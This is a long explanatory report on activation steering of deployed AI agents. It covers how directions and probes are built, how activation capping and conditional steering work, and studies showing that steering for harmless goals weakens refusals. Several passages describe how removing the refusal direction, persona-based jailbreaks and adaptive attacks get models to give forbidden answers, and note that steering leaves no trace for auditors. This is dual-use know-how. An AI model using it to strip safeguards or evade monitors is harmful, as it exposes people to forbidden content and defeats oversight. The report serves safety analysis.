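# Steering deployed AI agents by their internal states: risks, benefits and transparency

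## How an agent's internal states are read and used to steer it

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers the model computes as it runs. It leaves the model's weights, the stored numbers produced by training, unchanged. Researchers first made such alterations to find out which internal computations cause which behaviour. More recent work uses them to change a model's tone, truthfulness or readiness to refuse a request.

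An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser or a code runner. Agents can send emails and delete files, so the people who run them have good reason to check an agent's internal states before it acts, and to hesitate before changing those states mid-task. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether to steer deployed agents, and much of the disagreement depends on details of how steering works. The mathematics of steering is mostly adding and multiplying lists of numbers.

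### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) uses this model, among others.

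Every layer does two things to a token's vector x. An attention block brings in information from the tokens before it, and a small network, the MLP, then processes the result. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write this as:

x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

next x = x′ + MLP(Norm(x′))

Norm only rescales its input. The plus signs matter for steering because they mean that each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Each token therefore has one running vector, called the residual stream, that successive layers read from and write to. Its values at a given layer are the model's activations, or internal states. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Since the model chooses its next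 token from the residual stream, editing the stream changes what the model does. *VIAS* (2026), a method for steering a model towards several values at once, relies on this.

### From contrasting texts to a direction

To edit the stream usefully, one has to know which direction to push it. The usual method uses two sets of texts that differ in the trait of interest. For refusal, Lee and colleagues combined each of 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant answer, which gave them 10,000 pairs. For example, a request to explain dark matter appears once followed by "Sorry I can't" and once by "Sure! Let me".

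One then runs the model on both sets, records the activations at a chosen layer, averages each set and subtracts:

v = (mean activation on texts with the trait) − (mean activation on texts without it)

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives this formula under its common name, difference-in-means. Dividing v by its length gives a unit vector, which is the direction. In one variant, Lee and colleagues centred the activations and took the line along which they vary most. In another, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, took a model's average state as an ordinary assistant and subtracted its average state while playing other characters.

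The recipe assumes that a concept corresponds to a roughly straight line in activation space. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, claim only that this holds widely enough for edits along such lines to work in practice, not that it holds for every concept or layer. Another problem is that the subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets, so if one set happens to be mostly about cooking, the direction will partly represent cooking. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, designed their method to filter out such unintended differences.

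The projection h · v measures how far an activation h points along a unit direction v. It is calculated by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the products.

### How a probe turns an activation into a score

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and estimates whether some property is present, for instance whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. The simplest kind computes

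score = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a vector of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To train a probe one collects activations on labelled examples and adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels. In use, the operator picks a threshold and the system responds only when the score exceeds it.

Training a probe takes very little equipment. *Undercurrent* (2026), a tool for running probes inside a live model, used 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic, to train probes on the residual stream of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Each run took about four minutes on a laptop. Given one toxic and one harmless comment, the probes scored the toxic one higher 82 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. The tool can load such a probe and abort the model's output when the probe fires.

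*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect cyber-offensive prompts. The best probes performed about as well as a full language model used as a classifier, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, because they reuse activations that the model has already produced. Google DeepMind now runs similar probes in public versions of Gemini. Long prompts were the engineering difficulty, because each token yields an activation and averaging over all of them dilutes the signal from a single harmful paragraph. Probes that use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of tokens did better. Even so, the team found no significant reduction in the success of attackers who adapt to the probe.

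A probe's weights w form a vector in the same space as h, so one can rescale w to unit length and steer with it. Steering with w also helps check whether the model uses the information the probe found. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, are right to ask researchers to be careful about what they conclude from finding information in a network, because a model may contain information that it never uses. If steering along w doesn't change behaviour, the probe may have found information the model doesn't use.

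### Four ways to change an activation

The plainest edit adds the same vector to every token's activation at a chosen layer:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Steering has no effect if α is too low and makes the text incoherent if α is too high. Activations also differ in size between layers and between models, so a strength that is negligible for one can be overwhelming for another. Xenos and colleagues therefore set α as a fraction of the length of each activation they edit.

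A different edit removes the projection, which deletes whatever the activation has along v:

h ← h − (h · v)v

After this edit, h · v is exactly zero. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used it in *SteeringSafety* to remove the refusal direction from three small models, which made them answer harmful questions and also changed some unrelated behaviour.

Both edits apply to every input, whether it needs them or not. When Lee and colleagues added a refusal vector to a small Qwen model, it would no longer name two countries that use the euro. Their remedy was conditional steering, which puts a gate g in front of the vector:

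h ← h + g(h) · αv, where g(h) = 1 if a reading of h exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise

Their reading measures how closely h lines up with a second direction, which they extracted from harmful and harmless prompts. With the gate in place, the model answered the question about the euro and still refused to write a story romanticising suicide. *GAPS* (2026) uses separate gates for the individual coordinates of h.

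Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) show most clearly how much the gate matters, in *Chain of Risk*. They built one direction for each of twenty safety principles and switched a direction on only when the model's state was closer to the average unsafe state than to the average safe one. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this cut the rate of unsafe output from 0.60 to 0.15. Keeping all twenty directions on permanently cut it by only 0.05. On a larger model, the gated directions cut the rate by 0.40 and the permanent ones by 0.25. The reported rates are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests a small test set, but the gap between the two methods on the smaller model is wide.

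Activation capping sets a limit and intervenes only when the projection crosses it. Lu and colleagues give the rule for a floor τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and h does not change. If it is below, the minimum is the (negative) shortfall, and subtracting it raises the projection to exactly τ. Replacing min with max makes τ a ceiling instead of a floor. To choose τ, Lu and colleagues measured projections on 912,000 sample responses and used the 25th percentile. Capping a single layer had little effect, so they capped eight neighbouring layers out of 64 in one model and sixteen out of 80 in another.

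### A worked example

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, the direction were v = (1, 0) and the floor were 1.5. The state (0.5, 2) has a projection of 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 0.5, which is 1 below the floor, so capping adds 1 along v and gives (1.5, 2). The state (2, 2) has a projection of 2, which is above the floor, so capping leaves it unchanged. Adding a constant 1 along v would change both states. The table compares the four rules on these two states and a third just below the floor.

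| Rule | (0.5, 2) becomes | (1.4, 2) becomes | (2, 2) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 along v | (1.5, 2) | (2.4, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Remove the projection | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Add 1 only if the projection is below 1.5 | (1.5, 2) | (2.4, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Cap with a floor of 1.5 | (1.5, 2) | (1.5, 2) | (2, 2) |

The middle column shows how capping differs from conditional addition. Conditional addition gives a state just short of the threshold the full push, which moves it past a state that already met the threshold, whereas capping adds only enough to reach it. The second coordinate stays at 2 because every edit is along v. But the next layer mixes all the coordinates, so an edit along one direction can then affect anything computed from them.

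### The loop in a deployed agent

An agent works in steps. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) describes each step as reasoning about the current state, issuing an action such as a tool call, and receiving an observation. Steering happens within this cycle. For example, a company's engineers might steer an agent that tidies shared files by keeping its activation along a direction they believe represents caution above a set minimum.

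1. Read. The model processes the task, the conversation so far and the latest file listing. At the chosen layers, software computes the projection of each activation on the direction.
2. Decide. The software compares the projection with the floor. In most steps there is nothing to do.
3. Change. If the projection is too low, the software lifts it, and the remaining layers compute from the edited vector. This can happen at every token, so one step of the agent may contain hundreds of separate edits.
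4. Act. The model finishes writing its tool call, say a command that deletes a folder, and the tool runs it.
5. Read again. The tool's output joins the context, the model processes it, and new activations give new readings.

A system can stop after the second stage and respond without editing activations. *The cognitive companion* (2026) attaches a probe to an agent's activations to detect reasoning that has started to go wrong, with no measurable slowdown. It then offers three responses: silently add guidance to the agent's context, alert a human operator, or automatically reframe the task.

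Reading an agent's internal states and using them to steer it creates a feedback loop. Nguyen and colleagues use control theory to show that the standard edits act like a controller that corrects in proportion to the current error. Such a controller never quite cancels a steady disturbance, so they add a term that accumulates past error. They add another term to damp sudden swings. Their controller works from layer to layer within a single pass through the model, but a loop that runs through tools and files can fail in other ways.

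An off-target effect of steering that is too small to notice in a single answer can ruin a long task, because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake, its chance of getting through t steps is p^t. From this, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the task length at which success drops to one half: ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9 per cent. If steering lowered per-step accuracy from 99.9 to 99.5 per cent, success over 200 steps would fall from 82 to 37 per cent. False alarms accumulate too. If the steps are independent, a monitor that fires wrongly in 1 per cent of them has an 87 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 200 steps.

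This is too pessimistic in that real agents can correct themselves, but their errors are also not independent. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum, a trivially easy task, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were no less susceptible. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that inserting blocks of text harms a model's ability to maintain a running count far more than its ability to handle the current step.

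Steering can contribute to the same process, because whatever a steered model writes stays in the context and affects what it writes next. Xenos and colleagues held 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended theme. With plain difference-in-means steering, the share fell from 36 to 10 per cent as the model became repetitive. It fell from 93 to 80 per cent with their own filtered direction, and from 91 to 71 per cent with a written instruction. The conversations involved no tools, but they do show that a good first reply from a steered model is weak evidence that it will still reply well after 20 turns.

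### Who does the steering

Steering requires access to activations, which a text-only interface does not provide, as Xenos and colleagues point out. The developer who trained the model always has access. A company that deploys the model has access if it runs its own copy of an open model or if the developer offers steering as a setting. Lee and colleagues released a toolkit that would suit such a company, with rules of the form "if input is not about legal advice, then refuse". An organisation may want to enforce several values at once, but *VIAS* reports that different values can yield nearly the same vector, and reweighting cannot then separate them. Companies that run teams of agents could also use steering to keep each agent to its assigned role, which *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) studies.

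Users can steer an open model on their own hardware, and they can remove its refusals this way. An agent might also steer itself by calling a tool that adjusts its own activations. This self-steering still depends on someone else having built the tool and set its limits.

The same steering formula can serve different interests, so it matters who uses it. A developer may use it to prevent harm, a deploying company to keep a product on topic, and a user to get around the controls set by the other two.

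### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Two older ways to change a model's behavior are prompting, which adds instructions to the model's input, and fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training.

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The input text | The weights | The activations, while the model runs |
| Cost of setting up | Some writing and testing | Training data, hardware and time | Contrasting texts, then a search for layer and strength |
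| How to undo it | Delete the text | Go back to a saved copy | Switch the edit off |
| Where it leaves a trace | In the full input log | In a new set of weights | In neither |

Steering is close to prompting in the time and computation it requires. Lee and colleagues say that most of their experiments take under an hour to repeat, and the edit adds only a few additions per token. Ostermann and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for changes that should be global and permanent, prompting for quick and exploratory changes, and steering for changes that should be temporary or depend on circumstances. Steering is the easiest of the three to vary from moment to moment, but switching it off does not undo what the agent did while it was on, such as deleting a folder.

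Steering's greatest disadvantage compared with changing a model's prompt or weights is that it is harder to detect. An auditor can find a hidden instruction by reading the complete input, and can detect changed weights by comparing two sets. But a steered model can have an ordinary prompt and unchanged weights, with the only evidence of the edit in the software that runs the model. Ostermann and colleagues, who are generally enthusiastic about the method, warn that such run-time changes complicate attribution and accountability in deployed systems.

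It is also not clear that steering works better than prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that steering methods still struggle to outperform prompting, and *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) finds prompting competitive once text quality is considered. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) attributes much of the difference to how specific the target behaviour is. On Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, a difference-in-means vector scored 2.76 for the coarsest behaviours and 0.07 for the most specific, while prompting stayed around 3.0. The exception is Xenos and colleagues, whose filtered directions beat a prompt on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models they tried, but lost to it on specific topics. However, that prompt was one short instruction, and a company would write a longer one for its product. The better argument for steering is probably that it can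 still affect a model that has stopped following its instructions.

### Four positions

Some hold that developers should steer deployed agents as a safeguard, because editing an agent's activations mid-task can keep its behaviour within a safe range when training and instructions have failed to. Others hold that nobody should steer them, because an edit aimed at one behaviour can weaken the protections that training built against others. A third group thinks operators should read internal states and use the readings to issue warnings, block actions or stop the agent, but leave the activations alone. A fourth group would let the agent check its own states through a tool and request adjustments within limits that people set.

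## The case for steering as a safeguard during deployment

The argument for steering deployed agents begins with the fact that users put them in situations their training examples didn't cover. A developer can fine-tune the model again, but *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) gives the usual objections: fine-tuning is slow, works only as far as its data reach, and can make the model worse at unrelated tasks. Steering is quick to set up, so a developer could have a correction running the day after learning of a fault.

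Steering also acts earlier than an output filter, because it changes the computation that produces the text, while a filter has to wait until the model has written something. A filter could still block a harmful tool call in time, but then the task stops. Steering is meant to let the agent continue the task in an acceptable way. If the edit does damage, the developer can weaken it or switch it off within minutes. Ostermann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which steering changed a model's sycophancy (its tendency to tell users what they want to hear) about as well as fine-tuning did, while preserving the model's general knowledge.

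### How firmly training fixes a model's character

Developers train chat models to play one character, a helpful assistant. To test how firmly that training holds, Lu and colleagues, who devised the activation cap, had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from editor and lawyer to oracle and ghost. They assigned each role with five different system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation). Under each prompt, the model answered 240 questions meant to bring out character, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. A second language model judged which of the 1,200 responses per role really played the part, and the researchers averaged the activations over those responses to get a vector for the role.

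The Assistant Axis runs from the average of the fully played roles to the model's average state when it answers as itself. Lu and colleagues also looked for the line along which the role vectors differ most, without using the assistant's position. In all three models, this line ran close to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, where 1 means the same direction. This match is more interesting than the existence of the axis, because any two averages differ in some direction. Roles such as evaluator and consultant lay towards one end of this line, and roles such as ghost and bard lay towards the other.

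Pushing activations along the axis changed how the models behaved. When a system prompt gave Qwen the role of an economist and the user asked where it came from, it normally named the Alibaba lab that developed it. Steering it away from the assistant end of the axis made it claim to have been born in São Paulo. Llama and Gemma started to write mystical prose when they were pushed even further.

To see whether ordinary conversation could have the same effect, the researchers had three other language models play the user. Each pairing produced 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user. Messages contributed most to this shift when they pressed the model to reflect on its own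 workings, demanded an account of its experiences, asked for a particular literary voice, or disclosed emotional distress. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the assistant end.

Lu and colleagues call this movement persona drift, but their regression suggests that it is more abrupt than "drift" implies. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. A model's position on the axis seems to depend mostly on the latest message.

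Distance from the assistant end is loosely correlated with harmful behaviour. Models that had played a distant role in the first turn complied more often with a harmful request in the second (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52), and models near the assistant end very rarely complied. But the axis measures how far a model is out of character, which is at best a rough guide to danger. The "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave far more harmful answers.

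Attackers can exploit this looseness. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get forbidden output from a model, and a persona-based jailbreak does this by assigning the model a character willing to provide it. Despite the models' training, such jailbreaks succeeded 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time across the three models. The same questions without the persona drew harmful answers 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of the time.

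The evidence of drift is weaker for agents than for companions and chatbots. Most deployed agents write code or carry out bounded tasks, and requests of this kind kept the models in character. An agent could still encounter a persona-based jailbreak in a web page it reads, but Lu and colleagues did not test agents with tools.

### Holding a model in its usual range

Their remedy is to stop the projection on the Assistant Axis from falling below a set floor, which they call capping. They tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, each over several ranges of layers, and the 25th was best at reducing harmful responses without lowering ability. They tested capping on Qwen and Llama but not on Gemma.

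With the best settings, the cap reduced the rate of harmful responses to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent compared with the same models unsteered. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and a few settings raised them slightly. The 60 per cent figure comes from the paper, while a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where three of the paper's five authors work, gives roughly 50 per cent. If the unsteered rate was between 65 and 88 per cent, a 60 per cent cut would still leave 26 to 35 per cent of attempts succeeding. A cap like this could be one layer of protection among several, but should not be the only one.

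The result probably looks a little better than it is, because the researchers chose the settings based on scores from these same tests. The four ability tests also don't measure whether capping weakens a model's other safeguards, which is the main worry of those who oppose steering.

Anthropic presents capping as a minor intervention that leaves most behaviour alone. If the paper's description is right, I expect capping to change responses more often than that suggests, because the floor is set at the 25th percentile, which is also roughly where the average ordinary assistant response lies. Many normal responses would then fall below the floor, and capping would edit them at least slightly.

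The case studies better illustrate what steering offers over a filter. In one, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama and eventually spoke of leaving the world behind, and the unsteered model endorsed the idea. Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with the cap on. Llama then recognised the signs of serious distress and suggested that the user also seek out other people. A replay keeps the user's words fixed whatever the model answers, so it can't show how the conversation would have gone. Lu and colleagues also don't claim that the capped replies are the best way to treat someone at risk. But the capped replies are clearly better than the originals, and probably better for this user than a filter that ended the conversation.

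### Reaching the reasoning before the answer

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can be harmful even when the answer isn't. Li and colleagues ran 41,000 prompts through each of fifteen such models and scored both the reasoning and the answer against twenty safety principles. When a user asked how to poison someone's food, one model worked through possible methods in its reasoning before refusing. If an agent stores its reasoning or passes it to a tool, a filter on the final answer comes too late. However, harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer is rare, and occurred on more than 1 per cent of prompts for only two of the fifteen models, both small.

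Li and colleagues then tested their gated directions, one per principle, on three small open models. The comparison with permanent steering used only 20 prompts per condition. The main test used 2,000 held-out prompts from the datasets used to derive the directions and 2,000 from other datasets. The table gives the number of unsafe outputs before and after steering, and the average score on three tests of general ability.

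| Model | Unsafe reasoning, same collections | Unsafe answers, same collections | Unsafe reasoning, other collections | Unsafe answers, other collections | Ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 | 55.2 → 49.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 | 74.4 → 72.7 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 | 63.0 → 54.4 |

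Every count fell, including those for prompts from unfamiliar datasets, so the directions capture more than the quirks of one dataset. The loss in ability varied widely. The larger DeepSeek model lost under two points on average, but the smaller one lost 15 points on hard reasoning problems and MiMo lost 13 on school mathematics. Losses of that size would rule out steering for most agents.

The method is also limited in what it can change. Li and colleagues edit the last layer's output once, as the model finishes reading the prompt, and no later layer reads that output. If the software works as they describe, the edit can directly change only the first token the model writes, and it affects the rest of the response only through that token. Such a large effect from so brief an edit is remarkable, but the method is closer to choosing a safer opening than to guiding a long chain of reasoning.

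Li and colleagues rejected repeating the edit over the first eight tokens on the larger DeepSeek model after reading the results and finding much of the text repetitive or off topic. The setting had seemed to work even better, but the automatic judge may have rated the text safe simply because it contained nothing usable. Reporting only a fall in unsafe outputs could therefore make a broken model look safe.

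### Steering models that act

Robots provide a harder test, because a steered robot has to finish something. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. They chose ten neurons linked to words such as "up" and "forward" and changed how strongly those neurons fired, to make the arm move higher or faster. Earlier work had fixed the strength in advance. Babu and colleagues let it depend on the error, meaning the target height or speed minus the current one:

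strength = 4 × error + 0.5 × (sum of errors so far) + 1 × (latest change in error), kept between 0 and 20

Nguyen and colleagues ran the same kind of controller from layer to layer. Here it runs from one step of the task to the next, as it would have to in a deployed agent. A second version replaced the formula with a small policy trained by trial and error. The average share of tasks completed across four groups of simulated tasks was as follows.

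| Steering | Success when steering height (%) | Success when steering speed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Fixed, strength 5 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| Fixed, strength 10 | 71.3 | 57.9 |
| Fixed, strength 20 | 27.4 | 1.8 |
| Feedback formula | 71.0 | 72.5 |
| Trained controller | 73.9 | 76.1 |

Strong fixed steering ruined performance on the tasks. In one, the arm lifted a mug into the top of a microwave instead of putting it inside. Success stayed near the unsteered rate of 71.37 per cent with both feedback steering and weak fixed steering. The feedback formula hardly steered at all in these tasks, leaving the arm's average height within half a centimetre of the unsteered height and its average speed within about half a centimetre per second of the unsteered speed.

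The evidence for feedback is stronger in a smaller set of simulated pick-and-place tasks. There the trained controller and strong fixed steering raised the arm by about the same amount, measured by how high it stayed and for how long. The controller completed 47.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 12.5 per cent for fixed steering and 40 per cent for the unsteered model. The controller's lead over the unsteered model may be partly due to its extra training, which rewarded it for finishing each task. Feedback adds little computing time, about 8 per cent per step for the formula and about 12 per cent for the trained controller.

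These experiments concern movement rather than safety, and none involved a physical robot. Babu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to train a separate controller for every task, selected neurons partly by hand, and covered only a few concepts. The general lesson for software agents is probably that a fixed steering strength can look fine in one situation and ruin the results in another.

Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, studied a choice with some moral content, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Instructions alone did not reliably control a model's strategy. Given the same prompt and the same state of play, the defection rate of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, ranged from almost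 zero to more than 60 per cent, even against an opponent who always cooperated.

Chojnacki steered LLaMA3-8B using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a single recognisable idea. One feature responds to talk of good and bad faith in negotiation. Adding it brought the average probability of defection to 47 per cent, and subtracting it brought the probability to 75 per cent. The 28-point drop in the paper's abstract is the difference between these two figures. The unsteered model defected about 70 per cent of the time, so adding the feature lowered defection by about 23 points from the model's normal level.

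The setting is very different from that of a deployed agent. The model saw each of the 64 possible histories of three rounds and chose one word for the fourth, "green" to cooperate or "blue" to defect. Chojnacki also searched through a great many features to find the useful ones. In the much smaller Gemma-2B, a feature for "sacrifice" moved the defection rate between 22 and 69 per cent, while a feature for "trust" barely moved it, so a feature with a sensible label did not always have much effect. Chojnacki hypothesizes that good-faith steering would carry over to real applications, but this has not been confirmed.

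### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these four studies compared steering with a well-written prompt or a model fine-tuned for the same purpose. Chojnacki argues that prompts use up limited space, suit one task at a time and need much trial and error, and that fine-tuning requires carefully chosen data and can make a model forget other things. These objections are reasonable, but they don't show that steering would have done better.

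The omission matters most for Li and colleagues, who obtained their safe examples by explaining to the model what was wrong with its first output and asking it to try again. Their directions therefore probably capture part of what that explanation did to the activations, and a written warning is the obvious alternative to compare them with. *Steer Like the LLM* takes this idea further by treating a prompt as steering that the model performs on itself, and then building simpler edits that imitate it. If the best steering turns out to imitate a good prompt, a company that can write the prompt has less need for steering.

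This objection is weaker against capping. A persona-based jailbreak is a set of instructions, so a developer's written instructions have to compete with it, whereas a floor on the projection applies whatever the text contains. This is a good argument, and it would be easy to test by putting a firm instruction to stay in character in the system prompt and the jailbreak in the user's message. Lu and colleagues instead put the jailbreak personas in the system prompt, where a company's own instructions would normally go.

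The researchers also do not present their methods as ready for use. Lu and colleagues, who presented the Assistant Axis at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, describe putting capping into production as an open challenge and name shaping the model's character during training as a possible alternative. They tested no frontier models, switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, and think a single straight direction probably misses part of what makes up the assistant. Li and colleagues call their steering a proof of concept and leave agents that use tools to future work.

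The wider field has the same gap. According to *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), research on steering has mostly focused on how to construct the edits, and how to judge their reliability under deployment constraints remains an open question. A fair test for an agent would run the same tasks with a cap, with a prompt and with a fine-tuned model, and count both harmful actions and completed tasks.

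## The case against: side effects on a model's other safeguards

Most of the evidence against steering deployed agents concerns refusal. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a steering vector built for another purpose can partly undo that training without the developer noticing.

Let r be the refusal direction, a unit vector computed from the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Adding αv to an activation h changes its projection on r:

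(h + αv) · r = h · r + α(v · r)

Each edit leaves the projection onto r unchanged if v is at right angles to r (v · r = 0), but lowers it if v points partly away from r, whatever trait v was meant to represent. A difference-in-means vector can pick up this overlap by accident if the texts used to compute it differ in unintended ways.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported an early sign of such side effects. It tested 29 sparse-autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet, all related to social bias or politics. Turning up a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10 per cent and its age-bias score by 13 per cent. A feature for opposition to abortion moved answers about immigration more than a feature about immigration did. But two features for neutrality and balance reduced bias in all nine categories tested, with little loss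 of ability. Anthropic concluded that developers would need to evaluate a steered model carefully before deploying it. In a small side experiment, written prompts had off-target effects comparable to those of steering, so the problem may not be unique to steering.

### Harmless aims, weaker refusals

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer steers a model for an innocent reason. They built two vectors from harmless data. The first, for compliance, was meant to stop models from refusing reasonable requests, and they built it with the same method that Lee and colleagues used for their refusal vector. The second was meant to make models answer in JSON, a structured format that other software can read, and they built it by comparing requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. On Gemma 7B, the compliance vector cut refusals of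 harmless requests from 18 to 1 per cent, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 69 to 81 per cent.

The researchers then tested three open models from 2023 and 2024 on 400 harmful requests, first as plain requests and then through an automated attack that adapts to the model's replies. The attacker saw only the model's text and could not control the steering. The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of attempts that obtained forbidden output.

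| Model | Plain, unsteered | Plain, compliance | Plain, JSON | Attack, unsteered | Attack, compliance | Attack, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 16 | 11.5 | 77 | 94.25 | 88.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 38.5 | 20 | 71 | 81.25 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.25 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 71 | 93.5 | 90.25 |

The paper's text reports attack success rates of up to 99 per cent under adaptive attack, but no figure in its tables is above 94.25 per cent. The adaptive attack alone accounted for most of the success rate, and steering added 8.5 to 22.5 percentage points.

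The compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, and nothing in its construction preserves refusals of harmful requests, so its result is less surprising than it looks. The JSON result is better evidence for the critics. An output format has no obvious connection with safety, yet the JSON vector raised success on plain harmful requests by 11.5 to 18 points.

The size of the JSON effect is uncertain. On a second set of harmful requests, JSON steering lowered refusals by 3 to 5 percentage points according to one automatic judge and by 2 to 15 points according to another. For Llama 3 without steering, the first judge gave a refusal rate of 86 per cent and the second gave 25 per cent, so at least one of them is a poor measure. Still, refusals fell in every model according to both judges.

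Xiong and colleagues also tried the compliance vector on GPT-OSS-20B, a newer open model from OpenAI. The success rate of adaptive attacks rose from 62 to 84 per cent on a sample of 50 requests. They couldn't run the JSON vector on this model because the software didn't support it. They also don't report any test that adds a written request for JSON to the harmful prompts, so it's unclear whether a developer who wants JSON would do less harm by simply asking for it.

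### The shrinking safety margin

Xiong and colleagues offer two connected explanations. The first is that refusal depends heavily on the opening words of the response. A model that begins with an apology usually goes on to refuse, and one that begins with "Sure" usually goes on to help. They found that the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models differed most over the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and that the gap then levelled off. This may also be why *Chain of Risk* could make models so much safer with a single edit at the end of the prompt.

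The second explanation is about how a model represents the request. A linear probe can accurately separate harmful from harmless requests at every layer. Suppose the model refuses whenever a linear score like the probe's, w · h, is above a threshold, where h is the model's activation and w is a vector of weights. Steering adds αv to the activation, which shifts the score by α(w · v). The safety margin is the distance between a harmful request's score and the threshold.

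Suppose a model refuses requests that score above 0, a harmful request scores 0.8, and a steering vector meant to change formatting also lowers that score by 0.5. The score is now 0.3, so the model still refuses. But an attack that lowers the score by another 0.4 now succeeds, though it would have failed without the steering. A developer who tested only the request without the attack would conclude that steering had done no harm.

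The evidence for this second explanation is weaker. In a two-dimensional picture of Llama 3's activations near the last layer, compliance steering moved 61 per cent of harmful requests to the harmless side, and JSON steering moved 58 per cent. Yet compliance steering raised success on plain requests about twice as much as JSON steering did. The picture, which the paper describes as qualitative, therefore shows the direction of the shift but is a poor guide to how much harm follows.

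### Traits that raise or lower attack success

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *Chain of Risk*, tested a wider range of traits in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They used six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families. They steered each model towards nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and survival instinct, and measured attack success on plain harmful requests and under two simple attacks.

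Steering raised attack success by at most 57 percentage points and lowered it by at most 50. The abstract gives these figures as percentages, but the paper defines the change as the steered rate minus the unsteered rate. On plain requests, the changes were typically below 15 points, while under the simple attacks, steering some traits often raised the success rate by more than 30 points. The rate changed more in the larger Qwen models than in the smaller ones, even though the larger models were safer before steering.

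It was hard to predict a trait's effect from its name. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made attacks easier, as expected, but steering towards coordination with other AIs or opposition to LGBTQ rights made them harder.

Overlap with the refusal direction, r, was a much better predictor. Under one of the attacks, a vector's cosine similarity to r accounted for at least 85 per cent of the variation between traits in five of the six models. It accounted for almost none in the smallest model, though the relation did appear in that model under the other two conditions. Each fit uses only nine traits.

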